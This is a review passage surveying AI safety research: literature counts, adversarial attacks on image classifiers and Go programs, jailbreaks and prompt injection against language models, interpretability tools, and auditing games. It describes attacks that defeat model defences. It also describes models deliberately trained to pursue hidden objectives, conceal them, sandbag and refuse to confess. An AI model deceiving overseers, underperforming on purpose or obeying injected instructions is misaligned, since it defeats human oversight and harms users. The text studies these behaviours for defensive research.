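Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they address, and here the fields have more in common. Both study opaque models, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undocumented training data, data that change after training, and malicious use. They also share methods for learning human values, defending against attacks, and explaining a model's outputs.

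Ethics and safety researchers often want different things from the same topic. Ethics researchers who study opacity ask whether a person turned down by an automated system gets an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers more often study a model's internal workings in order to monitor or control it. When data changes, safety researchers worry that a model will perform worse, and ethics researchers that it will become less fair. One of the two researchers did all of this sorting from titles and abstracts, and nobody checked it independently.

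Bridging papers, which discuss the other field, mostly do not address engineering. About 20% of disengaged papers deal with robustness and resistance to attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers do. The two fields overlap on values instead. About a quarter of the bridging papers use or discuss reward models, usually with a focus on whose preferences these should learn. The gap over robustness matters in practice because remedies can interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier findings that methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups, which a team measuring only toxicity would miss.

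The study leaves out "sociotechnical AI safety" as a category because the researchers found it unclear what the term means in practice. This is reasonable, but it means the study cannot measure how much sociotechnical research there is.

### What safety papers are about

An earlier review by the same pair, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), is sometimes more useful because it breaks down the safety literature by type of risk. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023, followed citations from eleven influential papers, and screened 2,783 candidates down to 383. They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types, which are, from most to least common, noise and outliers in data, lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, lack of control enforcement, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks, changing data, and undesirable behaviour. Because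 the papers on existential risk fall within the least common type, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue against treating AI safety as mainly a project about human extinction.

The search terms helped produce that ranking. A paper had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data. The review also left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The review shows that a large body of safety research has little to do with extinction, but not what share of all safety research that is.

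Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms appear together in papers' titles and abstracts. The largest of four clusters was about people and society, with themes such as trust and accountability. The other three covered safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and adversarial attacks. Yet the most common contribution was a new algorithm with tests of its performance, followed by simulations of software agents. Many researchers apparently justify their work by its benefits to people but study only the software. The review may exaggerate this pattern because it excluded papers specific to one application, which include most research on how people use AI in settings such as hospitals and courtrooms.

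### Papers that claim to be sociotechnical

The word "sociotechnical" does not reliably identify the other strand either. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed language-processing papers from 2022 to 2025 on making AI behave in socially desirable ways. From 37,260 abstracts, they kept 1,089 that contained at least two of their keywords. They then used a computer to remove unrelated topics, which left 790, and three annotators chose 281 of those after reading the titles and abstracts.

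The annotators labelled what each paper wanted a model to do, such as avoid toxic language or respect a culture. Their most frequent label was "underspecified", which they used when the abstract did not make the aim clear. They also reported that the meanings of "values", "safety" and "fairness" varied widely between papers. This supports Chen and Metcalf's complaint that "sociotechnical" is used loosely, although the full papers may be clearer than their abstracts.

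A second sorting, by the vocabulary of the abstracts, put 75 of the 281 papers in groups about learning from human preferences and 32 in a group about harmful prompts and defences against them. Much of this work is sociotechnical in Dönmez and Falenska's sense, because people disagree about what counts as desirable behaviour, but it trains or tests models without observing anyone using them. Another 66 papers dealt with values, morals or culture, often by giving a model a questionnaire designed for people and comparing the answers. Dönmez and Falenska ask authors to state which behaviour they are aiming for, by what standard, and for which population. Readers could then tell whether "human values" in a paper means a theory of ethics or the preferences of a few hundred paid raters.

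Safety evaluations are a better guide to the strands than such labels, since it is usually clear whether an evaluator tested a model or observed people. In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the existing evaluations of generative AI and put them in a public repository. They described capability tests as the main approach of the time and reported three gaps, one of which concerned systems that handle images, audio or video as well as text. The survey is now out of date and does not cover the agents that companies have released since.

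### Research from AI companies

AI companies have the most direct influence on what a model does, so several researchers have counted these companies' papers separately. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by hand, using a language model as a check. Research on making better use of human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, interpretability for 24%, robustness for 13% and safety evaluations for 11%. Power-seeking and honesty accounted for 4% each, and provably safe designs and making models forget dangerous knowledge for 3% each. One paper was about a model deliberately built to misbehave so that it could be studied. None of the papers dealt with the safety of several AI systems interacting, or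 with controlling a model that its developer does not trust.

These shares cover only technical safety research, because Delaney and colleagues excluded research on the settings in which people use AI. Companies' choices about what to publish also skew the shares. A company can publish interpretability research with little risk, but a paper on robustness may teach attackers how to defeat the company's defences, so the real gap between the two is probably smaller than 24% against 13%. Companies may also keep a result private because it would help competitors, or because nobody wants to write it up.

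*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a later and broader count, covering 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities up to March 2025. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a language model to sort each into one of eight categories: testing, alignment, risks after release, ethics and bias, agents, interpretability, policy, and privacy and security. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, while the universities did most of the work on ethics and bias.

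Strauss and colleagues then searched for papers on high-stakes problems that arise in use, such as those in medical and financial settings, misinformation, persuasion, and false statements by models. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers addressed these problems (67 of 1,527 and 217 of 3,578, after dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions). These are shares of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers. Just 6 company papers and 16 university papers were about behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Only four papers in the database addressed moderation and filtering, although filters are among the most common deployment safeguards.

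The search probably missed relevant work. Strauss and colleagues' medical terms are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a study of whether patients follow a chatbot's advice would count only if its title or abstract used one of them. Deployment research and sociotechnical research also overlap only partly. An engineer can improve a filter on a released product without observing users, and a sociologist can study the workers who label data long before release. Still, a search with better terms would have to find several times as many papers to change the conclusion that this work is a small part of the total.

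Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that emphasises catastrophic risk. Their counts are compatible with that explanation but do not test it. Outside researchers also lack data on deployed systems, which would keep the number of papers about those systems low even if researchers wanted to write them.

Counting citations instead of papers makes the companies look far more important. Their 1,527 papers had 119,845 citations, while the universities' 3,578 papers had 78,858. One OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, with about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from the data. Including it would have raised the companies' total by about a tenth.

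Citation and paper counts both measure how much attention a topic gets, and some topics may merit little. Delaney and colleagues expected three approaches to progress slowly without outside funding: models made to misbehave, the safety of interacting AI systems, and provably safe designs. They added that funders would also need to know how promising each approach is. Paper counts don't measure this. For example, the 19 papers on interpretability could have made models much safer or hardly safer at all.

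## Attack experiments on models: adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness has a standard experiment, unlike most topics in the company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. An attacker changes a model's inputs to make it fail, and researchers record how often the attacker succeeds. Researchers have run this experiment on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, for more than ten years. The results show how far people can get by working on the model alone.

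### How small changes mislead an image classifier

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a neural network misclassify a picture by changing it very slightly. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy recount in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that, on some collections of photographs, people could not tell the altered picture from the original. A picture that misled one network often misled others with a different design or different training data.

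Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they behave too much like linear models, not because they are too irregular, as researchers first suspected. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, makes a convenient example. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so a model receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a linear model scores how frog-like a picture is, and an attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, a difference in brightness that few people would notice. He lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. Each change then lowers the score by 8/255 times the size of the weight. If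 the weights have an average size of 0.02, ignoring their signs, the total shift is

3,072 × 8/255 × 0.02 ≈ 1.9

Each change moves the score by about 0.0006, but all 3,072 changes move it in the same direction. If a score of 1 means a 73% probability of "frog", as it does in ordinary logistic regression, the attack cuts that probability to about 28%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.03. The combined effect of random changes grows with the square root of the number of inputs, while the effect of the attack grows in proportion to that number. A model can therefore classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify one that an attacker has carefully altered.

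Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although they allowed a much larger change, a quarter of the brightness range. The digits were still legible. A similar shortcut works on deep networks. The attacker calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the model's loss (a measure of how wrong it is), and moves every pixel one step in that direction. One deep network misclassified 89.4% of the digits they altered this way.

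The linear explanation is probably incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how a network's output changes along the path from a picture to its adversarial version. The path crossed many linear pieces, more than paths in random directions did. If the network were nearly linear around the picture, the path would have stayed within one piece or a few. The arithmetic above still shows that many tiny changes can be enough to mislead a model, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail so reliably.

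### Training on the attacks

One remedy is to add adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size was almost useless, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out. The improved network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%, so a user could not have spotted the remaining errors by looking for low-confidence answers.

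Adversarial training now usually means solving a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no element of δ exceeds 8/255 in size

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, f_θ the network with parameters θ, and L the loss. The inner part finds the permitted change to each picture that makes the loss largest. The outer part chooses the parameters that minimize the average loss under those changes.

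Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used this loop:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and add a small random change to each.
2. Calculate the gradient and move every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
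3. Trim any change that now exceeds 8/255.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 ten times in all.
5. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss, then start again with the next batch.

The loss in step 5 also takes the unaltered pictures into account, because a model that concentrates on attacks gets worse at ordinary recognition.

Searching for attacks means each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one. The method also needs far more data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model, which recognises photographs only 32 pixels wide, on 300 million synthetic pictures, using over 10^21 arithmetic operations.

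The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A picture counts as correct only if all four fail. The table gives RobustBench results for a permitted change of 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a harder collection with a hundred classes.

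| Model | Test pictures | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Current leader | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Current leader | CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Adversarial robustness has improved since 2018, but progress has stalled. The leading CIFAR-10 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. The leading model on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 page dates from 2023.

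More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues used a series of smaller training runs to predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. From a small test with people, they estimated that human accuracy on the attacked pictures is also about 90%. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Part of the leading model's shortfall from 100% is therefore due to a flaw in the test, and it would be fairer to compare its score of 73.71% with about 90%.

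How much ordinary accuracy a robust model loses depends heavily on which model it is compared with. The CIFAR-10 leader scores only 1.1 percentage points below the undefended model in the table. But the best ordinary classifiers score 99.5%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and the leader makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as they do. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones across four test settings and found that the robust models scored, on average, 7.7 to 29.5 points below the best ordinary model in each setting.

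Some of this loss comes from the older network designs that robust models often use, not from adversarial training. Robust models lost an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. About half of those comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The range for exact matches alone was 4.0 to 14.0 points, which is the best available estimate of the loss caused by adversarial training itself. A developer would notice even a 4-point loss.

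### Attackers who know the defence

A robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. A standard attack follows the gradient, so a defence can defeat it by making the gradient useless, for example by rounding pixel values or adding a random step. The model still misclassifies images just as close to the originals as before, but the attack no longer finds them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They designed attacks for each defence and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) concluded that most proposed defences soon turned out to have been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely.

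Researchers now expect an adaptive evaluation, in which the testers know how the defence works and design attacks against it. On RobustBench, MeanSparse, a method that dampens small variations inside an already robust network, scores 75.28% against the standard set of attacks, which would put it first. An additional attack that works around the dampening cuts this to 73.10%, which puts it second. Bunzel, who uses the standard scores, still calls it the most robust model. Another defence's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added attacks prepared on the model it was built from. Four of the published defences on the list have less than 2% robust accuracy, and one of these has 0%.

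Defences that make random choices are also weak against attackers who can retry. Suppose a given adversarial picture gets past such a defence 5% of the time. In a test with one attempt per picture, the defence would appear to stop 95% of attacks. But an attacker who can submit the same picture 50 times has a 92% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible, partly for this reason and partly because it makes defences harder to test.

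A mathematical proof of robustness would remove the need to keep searching for better attacks. RobustBench lists one model whose designers proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and the best attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%. A better attack within the 8/255 limit could therefore lower it by at most another 0.4 percentage points. But the model recognises only 44.73% of unaltered pictures, so it has little practical use. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, noted that formal verification is still very difficult for large models and for properties that have no mathematical definition.

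### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The board game Go is a good test of whether these failures come from mediocre models and a sufficiently skilled system would be robust without special training. Go programs now play far better than people do, and they learn by playing against opponents that play to win.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the new program. It usually won by leading KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the stones. The same method worked on other top programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

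The follow-up paper *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. One trained KataGo on hand-made positions containing the trap, another alternated many rounds of attack and retraining, and the third used a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped the known attack, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring trick, so the retrained programs had apparently learned to avoid particular examples of it but not the trick in general.

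Unlike a human opponent at a tournament, the attackers could play as many games as they liked against a program that did not learn between games. Even so, Go should be an easy setting in which to defend a model, since its rules are exact and the winner is never in dispute. KataGo's superb record against ordinary opponents did not reveal the weakness.

### Why language models are harder to test

Attacks on language models lack the clear rules of the image experiments. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that after a decade of slow progress on simple problems, researchers have moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

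The limit of 8/255 was a rough way to ensure that an altered picture of a cat still showed a cat. Without such a limit, an attacker could replace the cat with a dog, and the model would be right to change its answer. With a chatbot, the developer usually wants to prevent certain outputs, such as instructions for a bomb, whatever the user types. An attack therefore doesn't need to resemble an original message, and any text is allowed as input.

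A jailbreak is an input that gets around a language model's safeguards. Known types include role-play, persuasion, very long inputs and strings of apparent nonsense. Attackers who have a copy of the model can also retrain it or remove parts of it. Allowing retraining in attacks on an image classifier would be pointless, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can train it to give wrong answers.

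The gradient is also much less helpful with text, because an attacker cannot adjust a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel's brightness. Rando and colleagues report that automatic searches do little better than random ones and that people working by hand still find stronger attacks, which is one reason developers recruit people to search for failures. A low attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour) is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may be robust or the search may have been poor.

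Successful attacks are harder to count for chatbots than for image classifiers, because someone has to decide whether each answer is harmful. Most studies use another language model as the judge, and many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. People without expertise are not much better, because they cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because both miss the same harmful answers. Testers also have to check that the model remains useful, since a chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

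Prompt injection attacks avoid some of this trouble. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. Success can be easy to judge, for example by checking whether the agent sent an email that its user never asked for. But the test needs a realistic setting with working tools, which takes a lot of work to build, and the attacker can still write anything.

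The 2018 pattern has repeated with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks against twelve recent defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original tests were therefore far too weak. The new figures come from determined attackers with many attempts, so they do not mean that 90% of hostile messages to a commercial chatbot succeed.

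Defenders of current methods reply that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average. But in the version of their paper that appeared at a 2026 conference, they maintain that worst-case robustness has barely improved and that most models still produce harmful outputs under attack. The worst case matters because attackers can share inputs that work. If one input in ten thousand gets through, the average success rate is 0.01%, but everyone who has a copy of that input can use it.

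Comparisons over time are unreliable because companies change their models without announcing it. A researcher who repeats an old attack may be testing a different model or a new filter. Rando and colleagues fear that keeping defences complicated and secret reduces harm for now but makes it harder to understand how secure they are.

They propose separating research on practical security from research on the underlying science. Practical papers should demonstrate a failure that causes clear and immediate harm, even if nobody can define "harm" precisely. Scientific papers should choose a narrow problem with exact rules, as the image researchers did when they limited pixel changes. For language models, the rule might allow the attacker to add only a short passage of fixed length. This would make progress much easier to measure, but it would also invite an old criticism of the image experiments,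 that real attackers do not follow such rules.

### Laboratory attackers and real ones

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues complained that researchers cited security to justify allowing only tiny changes to inputs, yet rarely described an attacker who would have to obey that limit. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down, so they have no reason to compute a subtle pattern of stickers.

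Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made a similar point in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They examined phishing pages that had caused problems for a commercial detector and found simple tricks, such as blurred or cropped company logos. *Science of Safe AI* repeated the criticism in 2025, saying that many robustness methods work within "narrow and artificial threat models". Its examples of more practical disturbances for a vision system were rain, fog and man-made changes to a scene.

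This criticism is right about high scores, because a model that withstands every change within the 8/255 limit may still fail in fog. A low score is more informative. A model that fails under a tight limit also fails under any looser limit that includes it, because an attacker allowed to make larger changes can also make small ones. This does not hold for attackers who cannot make such changes at all. A vandal with spray paint cannot control individual pixels, so a failure in the laboratory does not prove that he can cause one on the road.

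Worst-case tests also find faults that average scores can miss. Ordinary classifiers score 95% or more on CIFAR-10 but close to 0% under attack, and no amount of testing on normal photographs would have revealed this. KataGo's ring problem could have gone unnoticed through years of ordinary play. *Science of Safe AI* says that statistical guarantees can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice. It also reports a concern that designing for exaggerated worst cases can make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

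Whether robustness makes a system safer in use depends on how often attacks happen and what they cost. Suppose attackers alter a share a of the pictures that a classifier receives. The leading CIFAR-10 model gets 6.32% of ordinary pictures wrong and 26.29% of attacked ones. The best ordinary classifier gets 0.5% of ordinary pictures wrong and, if it resembles the undefended model on RobustBench, about 100% of attacked ones. The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall when

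6.32(1 − a) + 26.29a < 0.5(1 − a) + 100a

which means when a is above about 7%. Few classifiers face attacks on anything like that scale, so for sorting holiday photographs the robust model would be a bad choice. But an attacker picks the mistakes that suit him, and these may do much more damage than ordinary ones. If each does 100 times as much, the robust model becomes the better choice once attackers alter roughly one picture in 1,300.

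The leaderboard gives the error rates for this calculation, but not the share of pictures that are attacked or the damage from a mistake. A bank that reads cheques by machine would have to estimate both from its own fraud records and from how often its staff catch a bad cheque before paying it.

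## Experiments on the inside of models: interpretability

Attack experiments can show that a Go program keeps losing to the same trick, but not which calculation is at fault. Interpretability researchers look for that calculation. They can record every number inside a network while it runs, change any of them, and rerun the same input. This is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain, but the hard part is working out what the numbers mean.

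### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The list passes through many layers, each of which adds something to it, and the final version determines which token comes next. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. Unlike the model's weights, activations depend on the text the model is processing.

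A neuron (a single unit in a layer) often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). This makes networks harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one concept. Neurons probably respond this way because a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. This is called superposition.

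Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and represents "Texas" by the activations (1, 0), "capital city" by (0, 1) and "chocolate" by (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active for both Texas and chocolate, so a researcher who knows only that this neuron is active cannot tell which concept is present, but one who sees both activations can. A feature is a direction in the activations that corresponds to one concept. This definition is loose, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) admit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their notion of a feature is still fuzzy.

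### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain information about a concept that the researcher has chosen. To build one for harmful requests, she would:

1. Collect prompts and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record its activations, x, at one layer.
3. Find weights w and a constant b for which w·x + b is positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones.
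4. Try the formula on prompts that she did not use in step 3.

Probes take little compute to train, but each one needs labelled examples and covers only a concept that researchers thought to look for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a probe may also recover information the model encodes but never uses.

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without any labels. It is a second, simpler network that takes in a model's activations x, describes them as a combination of features, and rebuilds them from that description:

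a = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here a lists how active each feature is, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which discourages using many features at once. Each feature's direction has a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking a and enlarging W₂. After training, a researcher reads the passages in which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "Texas".

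The tiny network above shows a weakness of this loss. If its activations are (3, 4), an autoencoder can describe them as 3 × Texas + 4 × capital city, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × chocolate, with a penalty of 5λ. Both descriptions are exact, so training favours chocolate for its lower penalty, even if the text was about the capital of Texas. Such coincidences are rarer with thousands of neurons, but a short and accurate description still may not match the concepts the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the data.

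Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and seeing how the output changes, because neither a probe nor an autoencoder can show this. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly completed it with "Austin". To test whether the model first worked out that the state was Texas, they found a group of features for Texas and took features for California from a similar sentence about Oakland. When they reran the Dallas sentence with the Texas features suppressed and the California features switched on, the model answered "Sacramento".

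Only the intervention tests whether the Texas features cause the answer, because only it changes the features while keeping the text fixed. Dallas is in Texas, so those features might appear whenever the word "Dallas" does, even if the model had memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" together. That memorised pair cannot explain why the model answered "Sacramento" when the features changed and the sentence did not. The intervention does not rule out other routes to "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. They sometimes needed a stronger intervention when the substitute was not an American state, and a strong enough intervention may put a network into a condition that it never reaches by itself.

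### Tracing a whole computation

Lindsey and colleagues chose which features to change by first mapping how features influence one another. Their method, circuit tracing, replaces part of the model with a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, trained to reproduce that part's output using features that people can label. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For each prompt, the researchers graph the active features and the strength of the links between them, then remove the less important features. Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically keeps a tenth of the features and about 80% of the behaviour the graph explained.

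The graph describes the replacement, which may work differently from the original. On a smaller model, the largest replacement produced the same next token as the original for only half of a varied set of test prompts. Researchers can add corrections that make the two agree exactly on a given prompt, but nobody can interpret the corrections. The method also treats as fixed which earlier words the model draws on at each step, so it cannot explain why the model draws on them. These limits make the interventions on the original model important.

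Some of the graphs revealed unexpected steps. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues, who built the method, estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The researchers compare their method to a microscope, and a quarter is a respectable success rate for a new research tool, but it is far too low for certifying a model. They themselves warn that the method is quite likely to miss the computation that matters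 for safety.

### Simpler tools often do better

Until 2025, many interpretability researchers put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a practical test of them. They reasoned that if autoencoders found a model's real concepts, a detector built from a few autoencoder features should work well on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

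The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, an openly released Google model. The researchers disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks. They also wrote harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as ones that asked how many words a harmful passage contained. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which included kinds of disguise absent from the training set.

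An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on activations reconstructed by the autoencoder than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

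The autoencoder's one success was revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a detector could have exploited. The researchers corrected this before the comparison, so the probe benefited too. But they thought they could plausibly have found the problem without the autoencoder, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) supports this view. In that study, simple methods gave similar results when used to look for accidental patterns and poor data, and adding autoencoders to ordinary probes brought no consistent benefit. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers wrote that promising results had misled them at first, and that the gains disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong competing method.

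Smith and colleagues responded by giving basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Among the defects they list, weak activations of a feature often have no clear meaning, and a general feature can fail to activate in cases that a more specific one covers. They refer readers to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) for more; its contributors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations. They also doubt whether a model has one true set of concepts for researchers to find. If it does not, a better autoencoder would not solve the problem.

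Researchers who continue to work on sparse autoencoders have a good reply, which is that a probe has every advantage when someone has thousands of labelled harmful prompts and already knows what she is looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that autoencoders may be worse for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Lindsey and colleagues similarly expect that guessing what a model is doing will often be harder than testing the guess, for which a probe may be enough. Smith and colleagues accept part of this argument and still recommend autoencoders for exploring failures that nobody understands. If this reply is right, autoencoder features should help people find a problem they have not been told about.

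### Auditing games

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up a test of that kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a weakness in how developers train chatbots. A chatbot learns to give answers that its reward model scores highly, so if the reward model has odd biases, the chatbot may learn to cater to those biases instead of helping the user.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to believe that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate or for answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to satisfy these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this objective then investigated the model. The researchers designed the experiment to compare black-box access, which means studying a model through its inputs and outputs, with white-box access, which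 includes its internal workings. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

The tools in the game included sparse autoencoders and methods that don't use the model's activations. One such method prompts the model to write the user's next message. The model has learned to hide its objective when writing as the assistant, but may reveal it when writing as someone else. Semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was also a good alternative to autoencoders. The game therefore shows that people can uncover a planted objective with various tools, but it is weak evidence that they need to examine the model's internals. Four teams are also too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of its users.

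Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game, from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which black-box access did not allow auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Such games are hard to repeat because players who know the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and trained 56 models for it to investigate. The 14 hidden behaviours included flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and invented citations on AI safety. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents that described the model as behaving that way. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

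The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write varied opening passages, which the model under investigation continued as plain text. Other tools that generated many varied prompts reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

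Tools that used activations did worse. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by about 4 percentage points. One tool pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, and cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. With this tool, models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

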